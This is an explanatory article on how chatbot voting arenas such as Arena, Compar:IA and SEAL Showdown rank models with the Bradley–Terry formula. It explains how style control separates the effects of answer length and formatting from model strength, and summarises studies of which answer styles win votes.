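# What style of answer wins votes on chatbot arena leaderboards, and what the rankings measure

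## How does a voting arena turn votes into a ranking?

A voting arena is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the one they prefer. The site uses the votes to compute a score for each model (the AI system that writes a chatbot's answers) and publishes a ranking of the models by score. The largest of these sites is Arena. On 22 November 2026, its text ranking covered 427 models and drew on 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026).

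Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley opened the site in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It first belonged to LMSYS, an academic research group, according to LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the announcement of the site's open-source ranking code. In 2025 the project became a company, Arena Intelligence Inc., and the site was called LMArena. It has been called Arena since January 2026. Arena says it has raised $250 million in venture funding. According to AI Engineer's *AI model evaluation and leaderboards*, the company reported in June 2026 that it had more than 10 million visitors a month and had collected 700 million conversations and 82 million votes. The vote total covers the whole platform, which also ranks image and video models, so it is larger than the nine million votes behind the text ranking.

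Developers watch the ranking because other people act on it. In April 2025 the programmer and blogger Simon Willison, writing about a critical study of the site, observed that billions of dollars of investment now depended on these scores (Willison, 2025). The bank MUFG reprinted Arena's 8 April ranking in *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026). LMArena has told its users that their preferences changed how developers train models and which ones they release. LMArena sells evaluations to those developers, so it has a reason to say this, but the claim is plausible.

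### One battle, from prompt to vote

Arena calls a single comparison a battle. Suppose a tenant asks about ending a lease early. Two unnamed models answer side by side. The tenant reads both answers and picks the one that "best fits your needs", as Arena's *How It Works* puts it, or calls a tie. Arena then reveals the models' names. Under the rules in Arena's *FAQ*, a vote cast after the reveal does not count, which keeps people's opinions of Google or Anthropic out of the ranking. The tenant can keep chatting, but Arena draws a new pair of models after every vote.

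Nobody checks whether the winning answer is correct. If one model gets the notice period wrong in three friendly paragraphs and the other gets it right in one stiff sentence, the tenant may well vote for the friendly one, and that win counts exactly as much as any other. People often ask a chatbot something precisely because they do not know it, which leaves them badly placed to catch an error. (A programmer can at least run the code.)

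Arena throws out some votes. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists a filter for battles in which a model's identity is revealed, and another for users whose voting patterns look statistically abnormal. These filters guard against biased or arbitrary voting, but they don't remove sincere votes for wrong answers.

Under Arena's rulebook, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), new and leading models may appear in battles more often than others. At least one model in each battle must be publicly available, but the other may be an unreleased model under a code name. A model needs at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, before it enters the ranking.

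### Who votes, and on what

Anyone can vote, as often as they like, without showing that they know the subject. Arena describes its voters as a mix of enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users. Willison described them as "a large community of model enthusiasts", which would make the votes less representative of the public.

The requests voters type in, called prompts, lean towards computing. Arena (2026) counted 3,086,586 votes on software and IT prompts in November, a third of the text total. In November 2025 Arena classed about a third of all prompts as hard and only 5.5% as expert-level. Most battles therefore involve prompts that Arena does not class as hard. Two strong models will presumably often both handle such a prompt well enough, so the voter has to choose between them for some other reason.

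### From votes to scores

The scores come from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It gives each competitor a single strength, and the chance that one beats another depends only on the difference between their strengths. On the chess-like scale that Arena uses:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

Two models with equal scores should each win half of their battles against each other. A model with a 15-point lead should win about 52%, one with a 100-point lead about 64%, and one with a 400-point lead about 91%.

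The number 400 is easier to understand in terms of odds. The odds of winning are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, so a model that wins 64 battles in 100 and loses 36 has odds of roughly 1.8 to 1. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 means 100 to 1. Equal increases in the lead always multiply the odds by the same factor. Statisticians usually write the formula as σ(β_A − β_B), where β is a model's strength and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). One unit of β is about 174 points.

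Nobody can observe the strengths directly, so software finds the set of scores that would have made the actual votes most probable. Suppose model A beats B in 64 of 100 battles, and B beats C in 64 of 100. Those results put A 100 points above B and B 100 above C, so A should beat C about 76% of the time. If A wins only 70% of its battles with C, no set of scores fits all three results exactly, and the software chooses the scores that make the results as a whole most probable. The same procedure can score a model relative to hundreds of others it has rarely been compared with.

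Each model gets a single score, even if it is strong at code and weak at poetry, so its rank depends on the mix of prompts. In November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the overall text ranking by seven points but led by one point on software prompts. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so their absolute level is arbitrary, and a score of 1,100 in one arena can't be compared with a score of 1,500 in another.

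Chatbot Arena adopted Bradley–Terry in December 2023. University of Michigan researchers later compared several ranking systems and found that Bradley–Terry could be accurate only when every model had fought the same number of battles, according to Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025). Otherwise, a new model could look stronger than it was. They got more consistent results from Glicko, a system used in e-sports. Arena's battle counts are very uneven, so it reweights the votes to keep the choice of pairings from skewing the scores. Even with reweighting, a new model's score stays rough until more people have voted on it.

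### How sure is a rank?

Arena prints a confidence interval beside each score. A score of 1,526 ±8 means that the votes are compatible with a true score from about 1,518 to 1,534. Intervals calculated this way should contain the true score 95 times in 100. Halving the interval takes roughly four times as many votes. In a version of the text ranking from mid-November 2026 that leaves out ties, the interval was ±13 for a model with 3,309 votes, ±7 for one with 15,792 and ±4 for one with 64,350. LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) once had a Baidu model in first place on 179 votes. Its interval was ±47, and its true place could have been anywhere from 1st to 38th.

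The interval accounts only for random variation in who voted on what. If voters as a group tend to favour a certain kind of wrong answer, more votes will only make the estimate of that preference more precise.

Arena uses the intervals to calculate a "rank spread", the best and worst places a model could plausibly hold. The best place is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. For example, the fourth-place model in the mid-November table scored 1,526 ±8, giving it an interval of 1,518 to 1,534. Two models had intervals entirely above 1,534, so its best place was 3rd. Ten other models had intervals that reached above 1,518, so its worst was 11th.

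Arena counts two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, even if their score intervals don't. The leader in that table scored 1,550 ±13, with a rank spread from 1st to 3rd. It tied with the fourth-place model because both could be 3rd, although the bottom of the leader's score interval (1,537) was above the top of the other model's (1,534).

### How close the leaders are

The top ten models in Arena's text ranking on 22 November 2026 were within 26 points of each other. The last column shows the result of applying the Bradley–Terry formula to each gap.

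| Place | Model | Developer | Score | Leader's expected share of wins against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | Google | 1,527 | – |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | Google | 1,520 | 51% |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | Google | 1,512 | 52% |
| 4 | Muse Wonder (Max) | Meta | 1,512 | 52% |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | Anthropic | 1,507 | 53% |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5 (High) | Anthropic | 1,504 | 53% |
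| 7 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | Anthropic | 1,503 | 53% |
| 8 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | Anthropic | 1,502 | 54% |
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | Anthropic | 1,502 | 54% |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | Anthropic | 1,501 | 54% |

So the top-ranked model should lose about 46 of every 100 battles against the one in tenth place. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives that week's intervals as ±10 for Carbon and ±5 for Argon. Carbon's interval overlaps with Argon's and with those of the models in third and fourth place, but not with those of models ranked fifth or lower. The votes support the claim that people slightly prefer Carbon to Claude Opus 5.5, but they do not settle whether people prefer Carbon to Argon.

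Scores were even closer in early September, when IT之家 reported that the top ten models were all between 1,492 and 1,507. *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* (杨, 2026) reports that first place then changed hands twice in under two months.

A gap of 26 points corresponds to odds of 1.16 to 1 that the higher-rated model wins. A presentation style that raised a model's odds of winning by 16% across its battles would lift it from tenth place to first.

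### Two other arenas

The French government runs Compar:IA, which it opened in October 2024 to collect prompts and preferences in French, since most such data is in English. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, report that the site had collected more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes by 7 February 2026, and that about 89% of the data was in French. Visitors need no account, and many come through schools and universities. After voting, they see the models' names and an estimate of the answers' environmental impact. The site has published a Bradley–Terry ranking since November 2025. Its makers call the positions "indicative rather than definitive" and say the ranking's main role is exploratory and educational.

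SEAL Showdown belongs to Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. During a conversation with a model of their choice, users are sometimes offered a comparison between its next answer and a rival's, which they can decline before seeing either. They can vote for left, right, both good or both bad, and a tie counts as half a win for each side. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) reported that at the launch in September 2025, verified users had a median age of 31 and 88.6% had a college degree. People with fewer than 20 battles each accounted for 95.3% of the total, so heavy users did not dominate. Coding made up 12.4% of the prompts, compared with about a third for Arena's software and IT category. The two categories are not quite the same, but the difference is large, and there is no reason to expect the two sites to rank models in the same order.

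### Measuring what goes with winning

In all three arenas, a vote records which answer won but not why. To look for reasons, researchers measure a feature of the answers, such as length, and check whether the answer with more of it tends to win. Features come in different units, so the researchers convert them into standard deviations, a measure of how big a typical difference is. Suppose that in four battles the answer on the left is longer by 300 words, longer by 100, shorter by 100 and shorter by 300. The average difference is zero, so the standard deviation is the square root of the mean of the squared differences, or about 224 words. If an extra 224 words went with 20% better odds of winning, an evenly matched model would win 54.5% of its battles instead of 50%. That is a difference of 32 points, more than the gap between first and tenth place.

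A feature of an answer can correlate with winning votes without causing the wins, because a confounder may affect both the feature and the vote. For example, more capable models may write longer answers because they have more to say, and may win more often because they are more often right. Length would then correlate with winning even if no voter cared about length.

Arena encountered similar distortions in 2026. In March it began turning one in ten of its single-model chats into battles, and in May it began counting the votes. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, as well as models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. The second bias could give an unearned lead to companies whose models people already use a lot. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry formula to keep these advantages out of the models' scores. Style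 control does the same for features such as length and formatting.

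## How can the effect of style be separated from the effect of content?

Arena introduced its method for handling length and formatting in August 2024, when the site was still called Chatbot Arena and was part of LMSYS. At the time, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model from OpenAI, ranked surprisingly high, and Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than their users expected. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) attributed part of this to presentation. After the researchers adjusted the scores for length and formatting, GPT-4o-mini fell and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

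An adjustment called style control splits a model's advantage into a part associated with presentation and a remainder, which becomes the model's new score. This remainder counts as the model's strength, although nobody measures content at any point.

### The ordinary regression

The Bradley–Terry scores come from a logistic regression, a standard way to estimate how much different factors contribute to the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. Here the outcome of battle i is Y_i, which is 1 if the answer on the left won and 0 if the answer on the right won.

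For each battle, the software also records which models competed as a row of numbers X_i, with one entry per model: 1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for all the others. With three models A, B and C, a battle between A on the left and C on the right has the row (1, 0, −1). Multiplying each entry by that model's strength and adding the results gives β_A − β_C, the difference in strength that the Bradley–Terry formula uses.

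The software then searches for the strengths that fit the votes best:

β̂ = the β that minimises (1/n) Σ ℓ(σ(X_i·β), Y_i)

Here n is the number of battles, and σ turns a difference in strength into a chance of winning. The penalty for a bad forecast, ℓ, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the actual result. When the formula gives the left-hand answer a 60% chance of winning, the penalty is 0.51 if that answer wins and 0.92 if it loses. The strengths with the lowest average penalty also make the actual votes most probable.

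### The same regression with style added

For style control, LMSYS gave each battle a second row of numbers, Z_i, which holds the differences in style between the two answers. It also gave the software a second set of unknowns to estimate, γ, with one coefficient for each style feature:

β̂, γ̂ = the β and γ that minimise (1/n) Σ ℓ(σ(X_i·β + Z_i·γ), Y_i)

Written out for a single battle, the forecast is:

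P(left wins) = σ(β_left − β_right + γ_length × length difference + γ_headers × header difference + γ_bold × bold difference + γ_lists × list difference)

One way to picture this is to treat length as an extra player, with its own strength, on the side of whichever model wrote the longer answer. If that side wins, some of the credit goes to length. The software estimates all the strengths and style coefficients together, so a model's score already accounts for the advantage it got from style.

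The four original features are the numbers of tokens (words or pieces of words), headers, bold phrases and list items in an answer. The last three are written in Markdown, a simple notation that chat sites turn into formatted text. A program can count all four without judging whether the answer is good, which is a large part of their appeal. LMSYS acknowledged that the choice of features was a matter of interpretation and suggested others, such as words typical of refusals or features that a language model picks out automatically.

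### Why the difference is divided by the sum

A difference of 20 tokens hardly matters between an answer of 500 tokens and one of 520. Between answers of 20 and 40 tokens it matters a lot, since one is twice as long as the other. LMSYS therefore divides the difference by the sum:

(count for left answer − count for right answer) / (count for left answer + count for right answer)

Dividing the difference in length by the combined length gives 20/1,020, or about 0.02, for answers of 520 and 500 tokens. For answers of 40 and 20 tokens, it gives 20/60, or about 0.33, which is 17 times as large. LMSYS then rescales these ratios so that the coefficients for different features can be compared. On a standard-deviation scale, a coefficient of 0.25 means that raising the ratio by one standard deviation multiplies the longer answer's odds of winning by e^0.25, or about 1.28.

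The table applies this to particular pairs of answers, using illustrative values of 0.25 for the length coefficient and 0.3 for the standard deviation of the length ratio.

| Longer answer (tokens) | Shorter answer (tokens) | Ratio | Standard deviations | Advantage to the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 500 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 3 points |
| 650 | 350 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 43 points |
| 40 | 20 | 0.33 | 1.11 | 48 points |
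| 1,000 | 500 | 0.33 | 1.11 | 48 points |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.82 | 2.73 | 118 points |

The ratio depends only on proportions, so doubling an answer from 500 tokens to 1,000 counts the same as doubling it from 20 to 40. It also can't exceed 1, which keeps a few very long answers from dominating the estimate. The ratio is cruder for formatting, since it equals 1 whether an answer has one bold phrase or thirty, as long as the other answer has none.

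The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, a benchmark judged by a language model, instead divides the difference in length by its standard deviation and then applies the function tanh, which flattens out large values. If the standard deviation were 200 tokens, both of LMSYS's 20-token cases would be tanh(0.1), or about 0.1. Scale AI's SEAL Showdown uses the plain difference in tokens, so a gap of 1,000 tokens counts the same between answers of 2,000 and 3,000 tokens as between answers of 50 and 1,050. LMSYS's version seems closer to how people perceive length, but that is a guess, and a different guess would produce somewhat different scores.

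### A worked example

Suppose model A wins 60% of its battles against model B. Its odds of winning are 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1, which corresponds to a lead of 70 points. Suppose also that A's answers are always one standard deviation longer than B's, that the two models format their answers alike, and that the length coefficient is 0.25 (close to LMSYS's 2024 estimate).

The regression uses the natural logarithm of the odds, which is about 0.405 for odds of 1.5 to 1. Length accounts for 0.25 of that, leaving 0.155 for the difference in strength between the models. One unit of log-odds is about 174 points, so A's lead shrinks from 70 points to 27. A 27-point lead means odds of about 1.17 to 1, or a win rate of 54%.

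The 54% is a forecast for battles in which the two answers are equally long. The result might be different if A's developer told the model to be brief, because shortening an answer might remove a useful example along with the padding.

### Where the coefficient comes from

The example took the length coefficient of 0.25 as given, but the software has to estimate it, and it couldn't do so from the battles in the example. If A's answers are longer by the same amount every time, different combinations of strength advantage and length coefficient predict that A wins 60% of the time, so they fit the votes equally well. The strength advantage could be 0.405 with a coefficient of zero, 0.155 with a coefficient of 0.25, or −0.095 with a coefficient of 0.5. The last combination would put A 16 points behind B.

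The software needs battles in which the length difference varies. Suppose A and B also meet 100 times with answers of equal length, and A wins 54. The logarithm of A's odds of winning is 0.405 when its answers are longer and 0.160 when the lengths are equal. The difference, 0.245, is the estimated length coefficient.

Real data is messier, but there is plenty of it. All models share one length coefficient, so the regression can also estimate it from battles between C and D, or between any other two models whose answers vary in length from prompt to prompt. The estimate comes mostly from how lengths vary across battles between the same two models. If every model always wrote answers of its own fixed length, the lengths would add almost no information beyond which models were competing, and the regression could barely separate the effect of length from the models' ability to answer well.

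This design controls quite well for one confounder, model capability. If more capable models generally write longer answers, their capability is captured by β and doesn't inflate the length coefficient, as it would inflate a simple count of how often the longer answer wins. In effect, the regression tests whether A does better against B than usual when A's answer is longer than usual.

### What can still confound it

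Those lengths weren't assigned at random, so whatever made A's answers longer in some battles may also have affected its chance of winning. For example, A might write long answers about mathematics, where it is better than B, and short answers about films, where it isn't. A would then win more often when its answers were longer, even if voters ignored length.

LMSYS acknowledged that its analysis was observational and gave the example of a reasoning question on which a model sets out its working. Working through the steps makes the answer both longer and more likely to be right. The regression can't separate votes for the correct result from votes for the extra length, so it attributes some of the benefit of being right to length, and a model that regularly shows its working loses points it deserved.

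Something similar may have happened at SEAL Showdown. Scale AI adjusts for loading time as well as for length and formatting, because users watch both answers appear and one may take much longer. Users favoured slower answers. Scale AI suspects that they take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, though it says that unobserved confounders could also explain the pattern. Claude models with extended thinking, which reason before they answer, are slower than the same models without it but beat them on difficult prompts. The adjustment lowers their rank for being slow. This may partly be a fair correction for users mistaking slowness for care, but it probably also penalises the reasoning that improved the answers.

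The error can also go the other way. If models tend to pad their answers when they can't answer a question well, long answers will have worse content on average, which will hide part of voters' preference for length. The estimated coefficient will then be too small and the correction too weak. It is hard to say which error is bigger without more information.

A randomised trial would help. Researchers could prepare two versions of the same answer, one with headings and bold type and one without, and randomly choose which one each voter sees. Since the words would be the same, any difference in win rate would have to come from the formatting. LMSYS said in 2024 that it planned such trials for length and Markdown. Length is harder to test because it is difficult to make an answer longer without adding content.

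### One coefficient for every prompt

Style control also assumes that effects are additive. An extra standard deviation of length changes the log-odds of winning by the same amount whether the user wants an essay plan or the capital of Australia, whichever model wrote the answer, and whether or not the answer is already full of lists. But people surely like more detail on some questions than on others. If length helps on half of the prompts and hurts equally on the other half, its single coefficient will be near zero, and the regression will make almost no correction for length on either half.

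Arena ran into a version of this problem with its search leaderboard, which ranks models that look things up on the web before they answer. The leaderboard opened on 6 August 2025. On 26 August, Arena announced that style had different effects in search than in ordinary chat, and that the search leaderboard would default to the plain Bradley–Terry model while Arena studied them. Style's effects could also vary within the text leaderboard, which mixes requests for code, poems, legal advice and jokes. Separate regressions for each kind of prompt would relax the assumption, but would leave fewer votes behind each coefficient.

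### Only what somebody counted

The original regression had only four style features, so a model could still gain from other aspects of presentation, such as a confident tone, a joke or a compliment to the user. Such gains stay in the model's score and look like strength. In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* tested an extension that covered some of these aspects by adding the number of emojis and a five-step scale of sentiment, from very negative to very positive.

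Style control can partly correct for features that the regression leaves out. When two features tend to occur together and the regression includes only one of them, its coefficient picks up part of the other's effect. In LMSYS's results, for example, the coefficient for lists fell by almost three quarters when the researchers added length to the regression, presumably because long answers tend to contain more lists. Similarly, if long answers also tend to be friendlier, the length coefficient includes some of the benefit of friendliness, and style control removes a little of that too. It would still not correct for a difference in warmth between two models that write equally long answers.

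Adding a style feature can change the coefficients of the existing ones, and with them the models' scores. Outsiders can try this because the ranking code that LMArena published includes an example of the style-controlled leaderboard, and Arena releases a fraction of its votes.

### From an option to the default

LMSYS introduced style control as an alternative view of the overall and hard-prompt rankings, and promised to extend it to the other categories. Within about a year it became the default view of the text leaderboard. When the site relaunched on 27 May 2025, LMArena mentioned style control as a feature that shows how preferences differ once style and formatting are filtered out. Under Arena's rulebook, the changelog has recorded every update to the ranking method since July 2025. It has no entry for the change of default, so the change probably came before then.

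Style control had become the default by September 2025 at the latest. Accrue's *Will Company I have the top AI model on September 30?* gives the rules of a prediction market on which company would lead the text leaderboard at the end of that month, and the rules specify the default setting, "style control on". The default was the same on 28 October 2026, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a page that tracks the scores.

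The November 2026 scores in the previous section's table are therefore presumably style-controlled already. If the regression's coefficients are right, a developer can't close the 26-point gap between first and tenth place just by making answers longer and adding bold type. A change in style that the regression doesn't measure could still close the gap.

The raw ranking is still available. Arena has published the full history of its leaderboards as a dataset, which includes the text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control. (Vision covers questions about images, and document covers questions about uploaded PDFs.) The leaderboards for web development, images and video have only one version.

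### The corrections for direct chats

In May 2026, Arena added two terms for battles that start from a direct chat, which is a chat with a single model. These terms work in the same way as the style features, but they describe the circumstances of the battle instead of the answers. The site picks both models in such a battle at random, so the model the user was talking to may not be one of them. Arena applied both terms to the text, vision, search and document leaderboards.

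The position term applies only in these battles. A natural way to code the company term is 1 if only the left-hand model comes from the company whose model wrote the earlier turns, −1 if only the right-hand model does, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a user has been chatting with a Claude model, and the battle puts a Gemini model on the left and a different Claude model on the right. The two are equally strong and answer in the same style. If being on the left is worth 0.05 and sharing a company with the earlier turns is worth 0.10 (again, illustrative numbers), the regression predicts that the Gemini model will win about 49% of such battles. Because the Claude model on the right is slightly favored, a win raises its score slightly less than a win over an equal model in an ordinary battle would.

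Position is easier to correct for than length. As long as the arena places models on the left or right at random, position is unrelated to the quality of the answer, so the estimate of its effect avoids the confounding that affects length. For the same reason, a bias towards the left mostly adds noise and shouldn't favour any one company for long.

The company term involves more judgement. Arena treats the advantage as a bias, and Scale AI has done something similar since it launched SEAL Showdown, whose regression includes an indicator for the model the user was already talking to. But someone who chose to chat with Claude may like how Claude models answer. A model may also be better at continuing a conversation that a closely related model began, which would be a real advantage to a user who sticks with one company's products. The correction removes these benefits along with any effect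 of habit or familiarity.

Neither term adjusts for the different mix of prompts in these battles, which tend to be longer and harder, with more coding and more detailed instructions. Arena also discards battles in which the user skips the vote, so every direct-chat vote it counts is a clear choice of one answer over the other. As Arena adds more of these votes, the overall ranking depends more on what people want in the middle of a long piece of work and less on their first impression of an answer to a fresh question.

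## Do voters reward longer answers and heavier formatting?

In 2024, voters on what is now Arena rewarded length far more clearly than lists, headers or bold type. LMSYS ran the style-controlled regression once with all four features and once with only the three formatting features. The table's last two columns convert the four-feature results into odds and Arena points.

| Feature | Coefficient, all four features | Coefficient, formatting only | Odds change per standard deviation | Points |
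|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | +28% | 43 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | +3% | 5 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | +2% | 4 |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.056 | +2% | 3 |

If two equally strong models compete, the one whose answer is one standard deviation longer has a 56% chance of winning instead of 50%. A 43-point rating lead would have the same effect. For comparison, 26 points separated first place from tenth on Arena in November 2026, and 44 points separated first from fourth when SEAL Showdown launched.

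A model would get the full 43 points only if its answers were, on average, a standard deviation longer than its opponents'. The advantage would shrink if rival developers also made their models' answers longer. The figures also come from old battles, with models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and both the models and the voters may have changed a good deal since.

### Why the list coefficient fell

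The coefficient for lists is 0.111 when the regression leaves length out and 0.031 when it includes it, because lists otherwise take some of the credit for length. Roughly:

list coefficient without length ≈ list coefficient with length + (length coefficient × extra length that comes with extra lists)

0.111 ≈ 0.031 + (0.249 × 0.32)

The 0.32 is worked backwards from the other numbers. It implies that an answer with one standard deviation more list items was typically about a third of a standard deviation longer. (The relationship is exact in ordinary linear regression and approximate here.)

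The coefficient of 0.111 describes how list-heavy answers fare in general. When two answers are equally long, the number of list items barely predicts which one wins, with a coefficient of only 0.031.

The coefficient for length barely changes when formatting is added to the regression, falling from 0.267 to 0.249. So on Arena in 2024, length accounted for most of the apparent preference for lists, but little of the apparent preference for length was due to formatting.

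### The Compar:IA study

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) is the most detailed study of style and votes. It uses data from Compar:IA, the French government's arena, and covers 137,293 French-language battles in which the voter chose a winner. Its main formatting analysis includes 116 models. Zilinskas works on Compar:IA, and Farzana and Benavent are at Université Paris Dauphine-PSL.

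The researchers measured only what the voter had seen. In 11% of the battles the conversation continued after the vote, so they cut each conversation off at the vote to exclude formatting that could not have affected the choice. They also removed any hidden reasoning stored with the answer. They then counted bold phrases, headers, list items, code blocks, emoji and tokens, and calculated several measures of language, including readability and sentence length.

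Like LMSYS, they adjusted for which models were competing. They entered each formatting feature alone, then all five together, then all five with length and language.

| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
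| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Variety of vocabulary | – | – | +16.8% |

Each figure is the change in odds per standard deviation. The last column covers 127,092 battles because some answers lacked a language measurement. The smaller sample doesn't explain why the figure for bold fell, since with formatting alone it was 20.4% in those same battles.

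An 11.0% effect corresponds to about 18 points on Arena's scale, and 16.8% to about 27. Length, the dominant feature in LMSYS's results, corresponds to only about 14 points here.

### Features that come together

The estimated effect of each formatting feature shrinks when the regression includes the others, because answers that use more of one feature tend to use more of the others. Suppose bold and headers each raise the odds of winning by 10% per standard deviation, and answers with one standard deviation more bold usually have 0.6 standard deviations more headers. A regression with bold alone would give 1.10 × 1.10^0.6, or about 16% better odds. Adding headers would bring the estimate for bold back down to 10%.

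With enough battles, the regression can separate the effects of overlapping features, but it has to rely on battles with unusual answers, such as those with plenty of bold and no headers, or the reverse. The more closely two features go together, the fewer such battles there are and the less certain the separate estimates become. The 95% interval for headers, for example, runs from 3.0% to 12.6%. Neither the 22.3% for headers alone nor the 9.1% with other formatting is the "true" effect of adding a header.

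Zilinskas and colleagues also tested whether one formatting feature helps more when another is present, such as bold in an answer that already has headers. They found no reliable effect of this kind in any of the ten pairs of features.

Models that use a lot of bold also tend to win for other reasons, which accounts for part of bold's apparent advantage. In the full regression, bold came with 29.1% better odds of winning before the adjustment for model identity and 11.0% after it.

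The 8.3% for length probably understates the benefit of longer answers, because the full regression holds fixed one of the language measures, the ratio of different words to total words in an answer. This ratio falls almost automatically as an answer gets longer, because words like "the" and "is" repeat. A *higher* ratio went with 26.3% lower odds of winning, so the ratio's coefficient probably includes some of the benefit of length.

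### Variety of vocabulary

The 16.8% for vocabulary comes from a different measure, designed to avoid this problem. It is the average share of distinct words in a 50-word window that moves along the answer. An answer that keeps repeating itself scores low whatever its length. In the Compar:IA data, the measure is almost unrelated to length (a correlation of 0.05).

It is less clear what voters like about these answers. They might enjoy varied prose, but an answer with more names, technical terms and concrete examples would also score higher. The association fell to 13.3% when the researchers left out capitalised words, a rough way to remove names, and to 11.7% when they left out common French function words. So names alone don't explain the association, though specific content still might.

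There is some evidence that voters prefer specific answers to image questions. In *VisionArena*, Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024) analysed 30,000 battles on what is now Arena and found that naming one standard deviation more people, places and other entities was associated with about 14% higher odds of winning. For requests to identify something in a picture, the figure was 28%. A voter who asks what a building is presumably wants its name, so this preference is probably not only about style.

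### Short and long conversations

Bold made much less difference in longer conversations. In the regression with formatting alone, it raised the odds of winning by 30.1% when the user had sent one message before voting and by 7.4% when the user had sent more. With length and language included, the figures were 15.8% and 3.1%. The effect of headers fell from 8.6% to 3.5%. The changes for length (10.9% to 7.7%) and variety of vocabulary (16.2% to 13.7%) were small enough to be due to chance.

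The 30.1% is higher than the overall 19.0% partly because this analysis limits the influence of a few battles with extreme formatting differences. That limit alone raises the overall figure for bold to about 22%.

Zilinskas and colleagues hypothesize that formatting helps people find their way around an unfamiliar answer, and matters less once they have seen how each model handles corrections and follow-up questions. This explanation is plausible, but the users who continued were not a random sample. They may have had harder problems, or continued because neither first answer resolved their question.

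The way the researchers counted formatting may also contribute. They added it up across all of a model's replies, so a lead of twenty bold phrases could come from one heavily formatted answer or be spread over five, which would probably be harder to notice. But lists were counted the same way, and the figure for lists hardly changed (9.0% to 7.8%), so the counting method is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

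About 89% of the battles had only one user message. If most arena votes are like this, the rankings depend heavily on single-message battles, where bold seems to help most.

### What the user asked for

The researchers sorted prompts into tasks by looking for French keywords. These are the results for bold and code blocks, with formatting features only:

| Task | Battles | Bold | Code blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
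| Explanation | 44,870 | +26.7%* | −1.0% |
| Writing | 12,587 | +15.1%* | −6.1%* |
| Code | 9,749 | +28.1%* | +13.1%* |
| Ideas | 4,408 | +19.1%* | +6.4% |
| List or table | 2,956 | +7.8% | +16.8%* |
| Summarisation | 2,943 | +34.7%* | −4.5% |
| Advice | 2,618 | +38.9%* | −1.5% |
| Translation | 2,451 | −11.8% | +23.2%* |
| Mathematics | 1,472 | +16.3% | +10.3% |

An asterisk means that the 95% interval excludes zero. With so many estimates, a few intervals will probably exclude zero by chance. Nobody has checked how well the keywords identify tasks, and about a third of prompts fit none of the categories.

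The overall pattern still makes sense. Bold helps someone skim advice or a summary but is of little use in a translation. Code blocks help with code and hurt slightly in ordinary writing, but using one coefficient for every prompt hides both effects behind an overall estimate of nearly zero.

The estimate for bold was also positive in all 14 subjects the researchers tested, from 15.0% in education to 63.7% in politics and government. The smaller subjects have wide intervals, so the order of subjects means little.

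### When extra length helps

Extra length was associated with much better odds of winning only when answers were short. Zilinskas and colleagues split the battles at the median answer length of 691 tokens, which is several paragraphs. One standard deviation more length was associated with 44.6% better odds in the shorter half and 6.3% better odds in the longer half. Expanding a paragraph to a page often adds something the user wanted, but a fourth page may not.

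The effect of length also varies with the kind of question. For image questions, Chou and colleagues found an overall length coefficient of 0.27, close to LMSYS's figure for text. The coefficient was 0.46 for requests to describe a picture and 0.36 for creative writing, but only 0.20 for code and 0.19 for homework. One standard deviation of extra length was associated with 58% better odds of winning for picture descriptions and 21% better odds for homework.

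Their explanation is that most models can describe a picture well enough, so voters choose on style. This fits the votes, in which people called both answers bad in 11% of battles over descriptions and 31% of battles over homework. If one homework answer is right and the other wrong, voters have a better reason than length to choose between them. Alternatively, longer descriptions may be better because they cover more of the picture.

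Longer answers also tended to win in Arena's battles between models that search the web. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 12,000 votes from March to May 2025. Length had a coefficient of 0.334 overall, or 40% better odds of winning. The effect was smaller for simple factual questions, with a coefficient of 0.156, or 17% better odds.

### SEAL Showdown and a second look at Arena

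On SEAL Showdown, Scale AI found that an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. These rates don't adjust for which model wrote the answer. Google's Gemini 2.5 models wrote the longest answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first before any style adjustment, so some of the gap must reflect the models rather than the length.

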